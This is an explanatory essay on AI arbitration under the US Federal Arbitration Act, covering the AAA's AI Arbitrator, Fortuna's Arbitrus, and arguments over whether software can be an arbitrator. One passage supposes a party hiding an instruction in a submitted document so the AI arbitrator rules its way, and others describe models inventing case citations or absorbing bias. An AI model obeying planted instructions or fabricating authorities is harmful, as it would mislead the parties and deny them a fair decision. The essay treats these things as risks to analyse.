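# AI arbitration by consent: whether contracts can give machines the power to decide disputes

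## How arbitration turns a private decision into a binding one

Arbitration is a way of settling disputes outside the courts. The parties agree that a private person, the arbitrator, will hear and decide their case, and that the decision will bind them. This arbitration agreement can be a separate contract, but it is far more often a clause in a longer one. The arbitrator's binding decision is called an award. Some services now use an AI system to do much or all of the arbitrator's work. An arbitrator holds no public office and has no police to enforce an award, so whether an AI system's decision can bind anyone depends on how an ordinary award gets its force.

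In court, a judge's power over a defendant does not depend on the defendant's agreement, and a higher court can correct the judge's mistakes of law. In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties negotiate, and nothing binds them unless they sign a settlement. In expert determination, a specialist such as a surveyor or an accountant answers a narrow technical question. The answer normally binds only as a term of the contract, so the winner has to sue for breach if the other side will not pay.

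In the United States the main statute is the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925, now part of Title 9 of the U.S. Code. An invented dispute shows how it works. A builder in Chicago hires a local subcontractor to fit windows from a factory in Wisconsin in a small apartment block. When the job is finished, the builder holds back the last $20,000, complaining that the work was late and two frames leak. Their contract sends any dispute under it to final and binding arbitration in Chicago, before one arbitrator, and allows a court to enter judgment on the award.

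### From the clause to the award

A century ago, American courts almost always refused to enforce a clause like that one if one side changed its mind, as Justice Stevens recalled in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008; text on FindLaw). Section 2 of the FAA reversed that rule by making a written arbitration agreement valid, irrevocable and enforceable if the contract involves interstate or foreign commerce, a requirement the Wisconsin windows satisfy. Courts can still refuse to enforce an agreement on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud or duress, and since 2022 separate rules have applied to disputes over sexual assault and harassment.

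In its handbook for judges, the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA 2024) explains that an arbitration agreement gives the arbitrator authority over the disputes it covers and takes away each party's right to bring those disputes to court. American courts typically enforce the arbitration clause even when a party challenges the rest of the contract, according to a 2025 overview on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. A builder who claims that the subcontractor tricked it into the whole contract would therefore usually have to make that argument to the arbitrator.

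If the subcontractor sues despite the clause, the builder can ask the judge for a stay, which suspends the lawsuit during the arbitration. Section 3 obliges the judge to grant the stay if the clause covers the dispute. In *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024), a case brought by delivery drivers with employment claims, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a party asks for a stay, a federal judge may not dismiss the case instead. The suit remains on the docket, and the parties can return to court if the arbitration breaks down.

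If the builder refuses to arbitrate, section 4 lets the subcontractor ask a court to order the builder to take part. A builder who denies having made the agreement can first demand a jury trial on that point. Both sections refer to the federal courts, but a claim of this size would normally start in a state court, which has similar powers under the state's own arbitration statute.

The parties now need an arbitrator. They can choose one together or leave the choice to an institution such as the American Arbitration Association, and under section 5 a court will hold them to the method in their contract. If the contract has no method, or one side will not use the one it has, the court appoints an arbitrator, who has the same authority as one named in the contract. In this case the parties agree on a retired construction lawyer.

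The FAA has few rules about what happens next, so parties usually adopt an institution's rules. The subcontractor sends in the contract, its invoices and dated photographs of the finished work. The builder answers with a site diary and a repair estimate. Each side comments on the other's papers, and there may be a short hearing. If the case depends on evidence from someone who never signed the contract, such as an inspector who visited the site, section 7 allows the arbitrator to summon that person in writing. An arbitrator cannot punish a witness who stays away, but a federal district court can, just as it punishes people who ignore its own summonses.

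After reading all this, the arbitrator finds that the builder caused the delay and that the water came in through another firm's roofing, and issues an award ordering the builder to pay the $20,000. The FAA doesn't require an award to take any particular form, but New York, Texas and Florida require arbitrators to put it in writing and sign it, according to the Mondaq overview. Texas and Florida also require reasons unless the parties agree otherwise.

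Chicago is the seat of this arbitration, meaning the place whose arbitration law governs the proceedings and whose courts can annul the award. Hearings don't have to take place at the seat, so the arbitrator could hear the witnesses by video from Arizona and the seat would still be Chicago.

### From the award to the builder's bank account

According to ICCA, most losing parties pay without further trouble. If this builder does not, no bank or sheriff has a duty to act on the award alone. The subcontractor has to go through a court for enforcement, which is the use of state power to make the loser comply.

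Under Section 9, if the parties have agreed that a court may enter judgment on the award, either of them can apply within a year for an order confirming it. The court must grant the order unless it annuls, modifies or corrects the award on a ground in the statute. To annul an award is to cancel it; American lawyers call this vacatur, and lawyers elsewhere usually call it setting aside. A builder who wants an annulment must serve notice of the motion within three months of receiving the award.

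The subcontractor would take this award to an Illinois state court. Federal courts hear only certain kinds of cases, and under *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022) a party that asks a federal court only to confirm or annul a domestic award needs a separate reason for the court to hear the case, such as a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. This dispute is between two Chicago firms over $20,000, so it does not qualify.

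DLA Piper's *US Supreme Court holds that federal courts retain jurisdiction to confirm* (2026) explains that the position changes if the dispute began as a federal lawsuit. Adrian Jules, who had worked at the Chateau Marmont hotel in Los Angeles, sued in a federal court in New York for discrimination. The court stayed the suit because Jules had signed an arbitration agreement. The arbitrator rejected every claim and awarded the other side about $34,500 in sanctions for misconduct during the arbitration. In May 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the court that had stayed the suit could also confirm the award, because it had never lost its power over the original claims.

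Once a court has confirmed the award, section 13 gives the resulting judgment the same force as one that follows a full trial. Like any other creditor with a judgment, the subcontractor can then have the court order the builder's bank to hand over money from the builder's account, or have a sheriff seize and sell one of the builder's trucks.

### What the court will not reconsider

So far the state has suspended a lawsuit, stood ready to appoint an arbitrator and summon witnesses, and made the result enforceable. It has also given up review of the merits, so the judge who confirms the award does not consider whether the arbitrator decided the case correctly. Section 10 of the FAA allows a court to annul an award on four grounds.

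1. Someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or other improper means. Forged invoices from the subcontractor would be an example.
2. The arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial, perhaps because of an undisclosed stake in the subcontractor's business.
3. The arbitrator ran the case unfairly and a party suffered for it. The statute mentions refusing to postpone a hearing despite good cause and refusing to hear material evidence, such as the builder's repair estimate.
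4. The arbitrator exceeded the powers that the parties had given, or used them so badly that there is no final and definite decision on what they submitted.

Section 11 also lets a court correct slips, such as an award of $200,000 where the arbitrator's own figures came to $20,000. Neither section lists getting the law or the contract wrong as a ground for a court to step in.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013) shows how far this goes. John Sutter, a pediatrician, accused a health insurer of underpaying doctors and wanted to bring a claim on behalf of a class of them. The contract sent disputes to arbitration and did not mention class proceedings. The arbitrator read the clause as allowing them, and the insurer asked the courts to annul that ruling on the fourth ground. All nine justices refused. Justice Kagan wrote that the only question was whether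 the arbitrator had interpreted the contract at all, and that even a grave error would not be enough to annul the ruling. Justice Alito added that if he had been deciding the question afresh, he would have had little trouble finding the arbitrator's reading wrong.

The Court contrasted the case with *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* (2010), an earlier shipping case in which it had annulled an award. The parties there had told the arbitrators that they had never agreed on anything about class proceedings, and the arbitrators ordered class proceedings anyway, based on their own view of good policy. The builder is in much the same position as the insurer. The builder has to pay even if the arbitrator misread the clause on late completion, but has an argument for annulling the award if the arbitrator put the contract aside and picked a figure that seemed fair.

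In *Hall Street*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that parties who use the FAA's quick route to confirmation cannot add to the statutory grounds for court review. A landlord and its tenant, the toy company Mattel, were fighting over who should pay to clean up polluted land, and they agreed that a court should overturn the arbitrator's award if it contained an error of law. The trial judge found such an error and overturned the award. The Supreme Court pointed to the words "must grant" in section 9 and reasoned that full appeals would turn arbitration into a prelude to litigation.

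Stevens objected that the ruling forbade courts to enforce a perfectly reasonable term that both sides had fairly negotiated. His objection is a good one if arbitration is purely a matter of contract. On the majority's reading, though, the parties choose who decides and by what rules, while Congress sets the terms on which federal courts will enforce the outcome. The majority left open whether parties could get wider review under state law.

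Some courts have also annulled awards for "manifest disregard" of the law, but since *Hall Street* courts have disagreed about whether that doctrine survives. Some treat it as one way arbitrators exceed their powers. The Mondaq overview describes success on this ground as extraordinarily difficult, so it would be unlikely to help the builder.

Many legislatures outside the United States have based their arbitration statutes on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a template that the United Nations' trade law commission issued in 1985 and amended in 2006. The New York Convention of 1958 requires its 172 member states to enforce foreign arbitration agreements and awards. By ICCA's count, their courts may refuse to enforce an award on only seven grounds, all in Article V.

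### When a language model drafts the decision

Suppose the retired lawyer gives the whole file to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and asks for a draft award. The model has been trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to favour useful and correct answers. It writes the draft one word or part of a word at a time, based on the file, the instructions and what it has written so far. The draft can analyse the invoices and the contract carefully, but it can also cite court cases that don't exist. Citations follow a predictable format (two names, a volume number, a court and a year), and predicting the next word doesn't involve looking anything up, so the model can invent a case that fits the argument exactly. Systems that search a legal database while they write make fewer of these mistakes, though they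 can still cite a real case for something the court did not decide.

Under section 10, a mistake about the law is not a ground for annulling an award. If the lawyer signs a draft that relies on an invented precedent, the builder has to fit its complaint into one of the section's four grounds or pay the $20,000.

The two firms might go further, drop the lawyer, and agree that the model's output will settle the matter. Contract law gives people wide freedom to make such agreements. They can, for example, let a published price index fix what one owes the other. If the builder accepts the model's answer and pays, no judge is needed. Whether the state will enforce the result if the builder refuses to pay is a separate question. The answer depends on whether the model's output counts as an award, because only an award entitles the subcontractor to a court order under section 9 without proving its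 case again.

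## What an AI arbitrator does, from assistance to sole decision

Whether a model's output counts as an award depends partly on how much of the decision the model made. The phrase "AI arbitration" gives little idea of this, because companies use it for everything from help with paperwork to software that picks the winner. It is more useful to ask who could have changed the outcome and whether that person examined the case.

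In AI-assisted arbitration, the arbitrator works out the answer and software helps with other tasks. Suppose the retired lawyer in the window dispute reads the invoices, the site diary and the photographs, concludes that the builder owes the $20,000, and then has a language model tidy the prose of the award. The lawyer knows the file and could have decided the other way. The software can also take on larger jobs, such as legal research or summarizing a long contract, as long as the arbitrator still works out the answer. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, offers a live AI transcription service, which fits this description.

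In AI-led arbitration, the software analyses the file and drafts an award. A lawyer then checks the draft against the file, changes whatever seems wrong, and signs it. The lawyer can still change the result, but starts from the software's conclusion.

In AI-only arbitration, the software's output is the binding decision, and nobody with the power to change the result reviews the merits. The arbitration is still AI-only if an employee checks that the claimant has paid the fee, or if an engineer can change how the software handles cases in general but never looks at this one.

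The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs the best-known AI-led service, defines these categories differently. Its July 2026 guide, *AI Arbitration Explained*, classes arbitration as AI-assisted when AI tools support tasks in a traditional case, and as AI-led when a purpose-built platform supports a defined series of steps. By that definition, an arbitrator who asks an ordinary chatbot to write the whole award is conducting AI-assisted arbitration, because the chatbot is not a purpose-built platform. By the two questions above, the same case is AI-led if the arbitrator checks the draft against the file, and AI-only if the arbitrator signs it unread.

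### A case before the AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm that hosted a webinar on the system, called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. The AAA built it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). Experts then labelled examples and gave feedback to refine it. The underlying models come from OpenAI, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a digest of an article in The Verge. The system also uses retrieval-augmented generation, according to the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*. The software fetches relevant passages from a fixed collection of documents and gives them to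 the model along with the question.

The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, which took effect on November 3, 2025. Suppose the contract between the builder and the subcontractor requires disputes to go to the AAA. The subcontractor files online with a short account of the dispute, the sum it wants and a copy of the arbitration clause. It also pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. A counterclaim would cost the builder another $2,500.

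The builder has ten business days to agree to the process and send a brief response. If the builder declines, the AAA refunds the subcontractor and moves the case to its ordinary procedure. Two firms with no earlier arbitration agreement can also use the service if both sign one for the dispute.

It is less clear what happens if the builder ignores the notice. The AAA tells users that both parties must agree to the AI process, yet under rule R-4 the case goes ahead even if the respondent files nothing. These statements are consistent if the builder had already accepted AI-led arbitration in its contract. If the contract only names the AAA, ten days of silence would be weak evidence that the builder chose to have software draft the decision.

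Once the case is under way, the parties make three submissions, with ten business days for each. The subcontractor sends its evidence and arguments, the builder answers, and the subcontractor replies. Since January 2026, a builder with a counterclaim has also been able to file a reply supporting it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a monthly update. There is no hearing, and under rule R-6 neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside the submissions. The process allows only two parties, so the builder could not bring in the roofing firm it might want to blame for the leak.

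The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and that side confirms or corrects the summary. It then writes an overview of the whole case, with the main issues and a timeline, and both sides can comment on it. If the overview mentioned the late completion but left out the leaking frames, the builder could point that out.

Meanwhile the AI Arbitrator has selected a human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose any connection that might raise doubts about their impartiality. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the software picks another.

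According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the human arbitrator starts work before there is a draft award, by reviewing and editing the software's summaries of the key issues. The software then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis. After that, the software drafts an award with brief reasons, any damages and a division of the costs. Under rule R-8, the arbitrator can approve the draft, edit it or rewrite any part of it.

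The arbitrator must issue the signed award within five business days after the parties' comments end, although the AAA can extend the deadline in exceptional circumstances. Either side then has ten business days to ask for clerical or arithmetical errors to be corrected, but the arbitrator cannot reopen the claims. By using the rules, the parties also agree that a court may enter judgment on the award, which is the agreement that section 9 of the Federal Arbitration Act calls for. They can choose a non-binding award instead.

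The parties see only the final version of the award, not the software's draft or its analysis of the key issues, so they cannot tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote the draft or left it unchanged.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) revises its rules from time to time, and the version in force on the day of filing governs a case. The November 2025 text appears to be current, since the AAA's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* page gave no later date in mid-2026.

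### Who decides under these rules

The American Arbitration Association says that "a human arbitrator always decides the outcome of a case." Under Rule R-2(c), however, parties who choose the process agree that the software will reach a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises.

The two descriptions are compatible if "decides" means having the last word, but Rule R-2(c) describes the process more accurately. The software proposes who should win and how much, and the human arbitrator accepts or changes that proposal. A business owner who had read only the website might think the arbitrator studies the file, reaches a decision and then uses software to help write it up.

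Rule R-7 supports the AAA's account in one respect, since it requires the human arbitrator to hear and decide the case. But the same sentence lets the software choose the arbitrator who will check its work. This is harmless if the software only looks for an available construction lawyer with no conflicts. It would be a serious flaw if the software came to favour arbitrators who rarely change its drafts. Nothing suggests that the AAA has built it that way, but the rule's only criterion for the choice is membership of the roster.

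The human arbitrator clearly has the power to change the outcome, but it is less clear whether they must examine the case. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trains arbitrators to review the software's work, and rule R-7 requires them to be diligent. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator ultimately responsible for finding and correcting mistakes. But rule R-8 directs the arbitrator to review the draft award, and no rule expressly requires them to open the invoices or the photographs.

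An arbitrator who relied on the platform's own pages could seriously misunderstand a case. The *Release Notes* of July 2026 from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) list fixed and remaining faults in its software. Because of one remaining fault, a page of case highlights could wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement, the document in which a party sets out its case. An arbitrator who read only the highlights might think that the subcontractor had barely argued its claim, though opening the subcontractor's file would immediately reveal the error. The arbitrator can also ask an AI assistant about the documents, and the AAA had just fixed a fault that made the assistant give the same answer about different documents.

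The AI Arbitrator is therefore an AI-led service if the human arbitrator does the job as the AAA describes it. The rules make it likely that the arbitrator will do so, but they do not guarantee it in any particular case.

### How many people use it, and how much time it saves

Uptake was slow at first. The system had one case on its docket, according to an introduction to *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reported that the system had produced no awards by March 2026 and attributed this partly to the need for both sides to agree. Agreement is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because a party that expects to lose, or that benefits from delay, has little reason to accept a faster procedure.

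There is no known report of an award since then. This is weak evidence that there has been none, since the cases are confidential and an award doesn't appear in court records if the losing party simply pays. According to the July release notes, parties may receive duplicate emails after a final award, and names in some awards did not match those elsewhere on the platform. The AAA could have found these faults in real cases or in its own tests.

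In mid-July 2026 the AAA still offered the service only for construction cases, but the service now covers commercial cases too. Both kinds of case must have two parties and be decided on documents alone. According to the release notes, the platform accepts only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California. The AAA also fixed a fault that made new filings default to a binding award, so users now have to choose between a binding and a non-binding award.

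The AAA's website advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. The AAA now attributes such figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator", but it published the 20–25% figure on October 13, 2025, three weeks before the launch, and said then that it came from early testing, so that figure cannot have come from customers' cases. The AAA has not explained what it tested or how many cases the tests involved.

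The AAA has also claimed a larger saving, telling Bloomberg Government that the system can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. Akin Gump reported the same numbers as a projection for a typical low-value case decided on documents. Going from 60 days to 30 is a cut of 50%, and going from 75 to 45 is a cut of 40%. A saving of 20–25% would instead reduce 60–75 days to roughly 45–60, so the two claims agree only if a 60-day case takes 45 days.

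The deadlines in the rules make the larger claim look optimistic. The builder has ten business days to respond, the three submissions can take ten each, and the arbitrator has five to issue the award. That is 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time the parties spend commenting on the summaries. If everyone used all the time available, a case would last at least 63 days, about as long as the ordinary cases in the AAA's comparison. To get an award within 30–45 days, the parties would have to file early. The platform now helps by bringing later deadlines forward when a stage ends early. But 40 of the 45 business days are allotted to the parties, and faster software can do little to shorten that time.

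The cost figure is hard to check because the AAA does not define what it includes. If it refers to the $2,500 filing cost alone, a saving of 35–45% implies an ordinary price of about $3,850 to $4,550. For the subcontractor, $2,500 would still be an eighth of the sum in dispute, though the arbitrator can order the builder to pay it.

In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, a second product that uses the same software. One party uploads its own documents and receives a simulated decision, which it can use to judge its chances or prepare for settlement talks. This isn't arbitration, because the other side takes no part and the result binds nobody. It could still affect how disputes end, because a subcontractor who sees a simulated loss may accept a lower offer. Quinn Emanuel reported that the AAA hopes the simulator will make parties less wary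 of using the AI Arbitrator in a live case.

### Arbitrus and the sole machine arbitrator

In a promotional video that Quinn Emanuel quoted, the AAA said that no one would trust an AI arbitrator that gave its answer two seconds after someone pressed a button. Fortuna Arbitration has gone much further than the AAA toward automation. It markets its service, Arbitrus, as arbitration by AI alone.

Arbitrus is meant to handle a dispute from beginning to end. The parties agree to use it and submit their arguments and evidence. The software applies the law to them and writes a reasoned opinion that cites its sources. No human arbitrator reviews the opinion before the parties receive it. Fortuna charges a flat $10,000, which is half the sum at stake in the window dispute. The flat fee makes more sense in a larger case, where human arbitrators' hourly fees could come to many times that amount.

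If Arbitrus works as Fortuna markets it, no person who could change the outcome examines the case, and the arbitration is AI-only. But if a Fortuna employee read every file and could correct the opinion before it was issued, the service would be AI-led, whatever Fortuna called it. That employee would be an unnamed arbitrator, and the parties would want to know who it was.

No award by Arbitrus in a real dispute appears to be public, though, as with the AAA, confidentiality means that unreported awards can't be ruled out. Fortuna's published test used 100 invented scenarios. Its founders hope that private arbitration will lead to automated government, which goes far beyond anything the service has been shown to do. No judge can rule on whether an Arbitrus decision is binding until a winner takes one to court and the loser resists it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told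 Bloomberg Government that enforcement under the Federal Arbitration Act is questionable when no human signs off on the award.

That gives companies a strong reason to add a human signature. It also raises the question of how much the person signing has to do.

### Two hundred drafts without a change

Suppose an arbitrator handles 200 small construction cases on an AI-led platform and, in each one, signs the software's draft award without changing a word. Is this still AI-led arbitration?

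The arbitrator could have changed any of the awards, so whether the arbitrator decided the cases depends on whether they examined them. An arbitrator who read each file and compared it with the draft decided all 200 cases, even if they agreed with every draft. Agreeing every time is not a sign of laziness if the drafts are good and the disputes are simple. If the arbitrator only scrolled to the bottom of each draft and signed, the awards would be AI-only in substance. A court might regard that as improper delegation, which means handing over a decision that the parties had entrusted to the arbitrator personally. If the arbitrator read the first thirty files carefully and then stopped, only those thirty awards would count as the arbitrator's own decisions.

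The unbroken run is informative only if one knows how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose that one draft in twenty contains a mistake that a careful reader would correct, and that the mistakes occur independently. The chance that 200 drafts contain no such mistake is then about one in 28,500, so the arbitrator almost certainly missed or ignored some. If only one draft in 200 contains a mistake, the chance is about 37%, and the run is very weak evidence about how carefully the arbitrator reads. An institution could estimate the error rate by giving a sample of the same files to other arbitrators who had not seen the drafts. It could also put deliberate mistakes into practice cases and count how many its arbitrators catch.

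On the AAA's platform, an arbitrator could leave the draft award unchanged and still have shaped the decision. The arbitrator edits the key issues and comments on the analysis before the software writes the award, so the draft may already contain the arbitrator's corrections. For example, an arbitrator who had told the software that the builder caused the delay would not need to change a draft with the same conclusion. The record of those earlier steps would therefore be better evidence of the arbitrator's involvement than the number of edits to the final text.

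Those steps protect the parties only if the arbitrator takes them seriously. Until the AAA fixed the fault in its July 2026 release, arbitrators could set the amounts of an award before completing the required feedback on the key issues. The software can now require them to fill in the feedback, but it cannot ensure that they think about it. The economics do not encourage long reviews either. The AAA has told arbitrators that the system will increase the speed and volume of cases, and a filing cost of $2,500 has to cover both the institution and the arbitrator's time.

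Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* (June 2026) asked how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI when an award contains no glaring errors such as invented cases. A party to an AAA case would find this difficult. The party never sees the draft, and under rule R-12 it has agreed not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify in court about the arbitration. It can request copies of case documents under rule R-11, but only those that the AAA considers neither privileged nor confidential. A builder who lost the last of the 200 cases would have very little means of finding out whether the person who signed the award had read the file.

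## Whether the law allows software to be an arbitrator

Suppose the builder and the subcontractor name an AI system as their sole arbitrator, and the builder loses and refuses to pay. Before confirming the output as an award, a court would have to decide whether software can be an "arbitrator" under the FAA.

No American court appears to have decided whether the law allows software to be an arbitrator. One petition, reprinted in part by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, raised a closely related question. The losing party in an arbitration claimed that the arbitrator had relied on AI to reach the ruling, and argued that a contract calling for "a neutral arbitrator" had promised a human one. The court dismissed the petition on procedural grounds. Legal scholars have addressed directly whether software can be an arbitrator, and they disagree.

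### The argument that the FAA permits it

The case for enforcing an AI-only award has four steps.

1. The FAA requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.
2. Nothing in the Act defines an arbitrator or requires one to be human.
3. The parties can therefore choose any decision-maker they like.
4. If they choose an AI system, a court must confirm its award like any other.

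Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, defend this position in full. For the first step they rely on *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that the FAA overrode a California rule against certain waivers of class proceedings. The Court reasoned that the Act's main purpose is to have courts enforce arbitration agreements as written. Broyde and Mei set aside whether an AI system is a person. In their view, outsiders have no good reason to forbid an AI arbitrator once informed adults have agreed to one.

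For the third step, the paper quotes Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 1994 that parties can stipulate "whatever procedures they want". Posner made exceptions for trial by battle or ordeal and, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". This is weak support, because Posner was discussing punitive damages, and a joke about which decision-makers a court might reject doesn't show that a court would accept software.

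In *Stranger Disputes*, Szalai (2025) concludes from the Act's text, history and policy that an AI arbitrator's award should be final and binding. Szalai points out that the Act never defines arbitration. Merchants' organisations pressed for the Act because they wanted quick, cheap decisions, which software offers. Szalai nevertheless considers AI arbitrators unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes.

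*We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes the FAA as a "broad mandate" for private parties to govern their own disputes. It cites section 5, which requires courts to follow the parties' chosen method of appointing an arbitrator. Gandall and McLaren run Fortuna, so they have a financial interest in whether the law allows software to arbitrate.

### What "arbitration" meant in 1925

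Section 2 of the FAA covers agreements to settle a controversy "by arbitration". A court must enforce the terms of such an agreement, but it must first be satisfied that the process is arbitration. Horton (2024), in *Forced Robot Arbitration*, cites a 2008 appeals court decision that a process falls outside the Act if it isn't arbitration as Congress understood the word. In that case, the court refused to enforce a clause under the FAA that let the parties mediate instead, even though both sides had agreed to it.

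In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted an undefined term in this statute, "contracts of employment", by asking what it meant to ordinary people in 1925 and consulting dictionaries of the period. By the same method, "arbitrator" fairly clearly means a person. The 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* defined an arbitrator as "a private, disinterested person, chosen by the parties to a disputed question". Webster's dictionary of 1913 also began its definition with "a person".

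Horton accepts that old statutes often apply to new inventions, and thinks it irrelevant that Congress had never heard of AI. A 1930 law on motor cars covers a Volkswagen because it completely fits the 1930 meaning of "motor car", but software doesn't fit a definition that begins with "person".

A defender of AI arbitration could answer that the dictionaries mentioned a person only because nobody had seen anything else do the job. A dictionary from 1920 would have defined a chef as a person too, and many people would now call a cooking robot a chef. Evans (2026) rejects this comparison in *The Silicon Arbiter*, arguing that cooking consists of physical tasks with measurable results, while an arbitrator has to judge whether someone acted reasonably or in good faith, a kind of judgment that software can only simulate.

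This makes the meaning of a 1925 statute depend on how good AI is. *Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration*, published by the American Arbitration Association in January 2026, has the same problem. It concludes that AI may not currently be appointed because it cannot work as a human brain does, and it cites a 2023 paper on ChatGPT for the claim that such systems can't write a properly reasoned award. Models have improved a great deal since 2023. If ability were the test, software could come to qualify as an arbitrator without any change in the law, and an incompetent human might not qualify.

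*The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards*, a post on the lawyer's blog Letters Blogatory, examines the powers and failings that the statute attributes to arbitrators. The post endorses the view that humans have capacities no machine can have, but deliberately does not rely on it because many readers would probably disagree.

The Act's history gives each side only limited support. The Supreme Court has called the record "quite sparse". Horton finds passages in which legislators complained about the cost and delay of lawsuits, which support Szalai's position. But Julius Henry Cohen, who drafted the Act, praised arbitration for allowing decisions by the standards of the business world, and expected the parties to choose bankers, merchants and architects. Software trained on hundreds of construction awards might apply the trade's standards quite well, but it would have no experience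 of working in the trade.

### Provisions written with people in mind

Section 5 of the FAA gives a court-appointed arbitrator the same powers "as if he or they had been specifically named". Horton compares "he or they" with the Patent Act's "himself or herself". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court relied partly on the Patent Act's wording when it held that an AI system cannot be an inventor. However, the Patent Act also describes inventors as "individuals", as Horton admits, and the FAA has no equivalent term.

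The pronoun "he" also can't show that every arbitrator must be a human being. Horton accepts that a law firm or an accounting company could be an arbitrator, because federal law already treated corporations as persons when Congress passed the FAA. On that reading, "he" can refer to a company. The reading still excludes software, but only because software is neither a human being nor a corporation.

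Section 7 is better evidence, because it allows arbitrators to summon witnesses "to attend before them" and requires the arbitrators to sign the summons. According to Letters Blogatory, it makes no sense to imagine a witness attending before an algorithm. Nobody would need this power in a case like the window dispute, which the parties could argue entirely on paper. Still, a federal court can punish a witness who ignores the summons, and Congress is more likely to have given such power to someone who could be held responsible for how it was used.

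Evans began analyzing the statute in an earlier issue of The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026). There Evans also relies on section 9 as requiring arbitrators to sign the award, but section 9 contains no such requirement. The FAA's signature rule is in section 7 and applies only to summonses.

The main dispute is over the grounds for annulment in section 10. Both sides believe that software cannot be corrupt. Evans infers that Congress must have been writing about humans, since there would be no point in guarding against failings the decision-maker can't have. Gandall and colleagues infer that software is safer, because a robot "physically cannot be partial". Broyde and Mei likewise argue that an AI arbitrator preserves the integrity of the process because it is incapable of misconduct.

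Neither inference is safe. A rule against corrupt arbitrators doesn't by itself ban arbitrators that can't be corrupted, just as a law against drunk driving doesn't ban driverless cars. But section 10 provides most of a losing party's protection. If it wouldn't work when software made the decision, that is a reason to doubt that Congress's scheme extends to software.

Some grounds for annulling an award would still work if the arbitrator were software. A court can annul an award "procured by" fraud, which includes fraud by the parties. If the subcontractor hid an instruction in a document telling the software to rule in its favour, the builder could object on this ground. Evans reads the ground too narrowly, as if it required a dishonest arbitrator. A court could also tell whether software had exceeded its powers by comparing its output with the dispute that the parties submitted.

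The misconduct ground fits software less well. Suppose the builder's site diary is too long for the system, which drops the second half without warning. The builder has lost the chance to have material evidence considered, just as if a human arbitrator had refused to read it. But to annul the award on this ground, a court would have to find the software "guilty of misconduct" or stretch those words to cover a technical fault.

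Evident partiality is the hardest case. Suppose a model has learned from past awards to favour subcontractors slightly. The builder can't point to a payment or friendship, which is the sort of evidence courts normally look for. Evans calls the result a "vacatur gap", in which errors and biases escape review. Gandall and colleagues reply that a rigged program leaves a trail in its code. That is true if someone wrote an instruction to favour one side, but a bias absorbed from training data doesn't appear in any line of code. It might appear in statistics on hundreds of similar cases, which a builder with one case is unlikely to have.

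The gap is therefore real but smaller than Evans claims. It counts against the defenders' reading because the statute they rely on has safeguards against bias that would be largely useless to the losing party.

### Whether an arbitrator needs legal personality

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Adults and companies are legal persons, but software is not, so it can't sign a contract, own money or be a defendant. This matters because an arbitrator has duties, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, and because someone may need to remove or replace one.

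If the contract names a particular model and the company that runs it installs a new version halfway through the case, it is unclear whether the parties still have the arbitrator they chose. If the company withdraws the model, section 5 allows a court to fill the vacancy. The court would probably appoint a human, which the two firms were trying to avoid.

These problems alone do not prevent software from being an arbitrator. American law already protects human arbitrators from most lawsuits over their decisions, so it matters little that nobody can sue software. The parties could also name a company as the arbitrator and let it use the software. Fortuna, for example, could disclose its business links with the two firms, sign the award, and step down if a party objected.

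Appointing a company as arbitrator and letting its software decide is probably the best defense of AI-only arbitration under the FAA, because a court doesn't have to treat a program as a person. It fits Horton's view that companies can be arbitrators. Evans would object that a company can judge a case only through the people who work for it. Horton's own test for arrangements that combine humans and AI is whether a "person" has meaningful input, and it isn't clear that a company provides any by leaving its software to run unattended. The idea is also almost untested, since a study Horton cites reports virtually no known public cases of a company serving as arbitrator.

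### The limits of choice, and the role of the states

Evans and Letters Blogatory answer the argument from free choice with *Hall Street v. Mattel*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let parties add to the statutory grounds for review. They argue that parties who can't rewrite section 10 can't redefine "arbitrator" either. Evans adds that contract law may bind two people who agree to follow an astrologer's instructions, but a court wouldn't confirm the astrologer's answer as an award.

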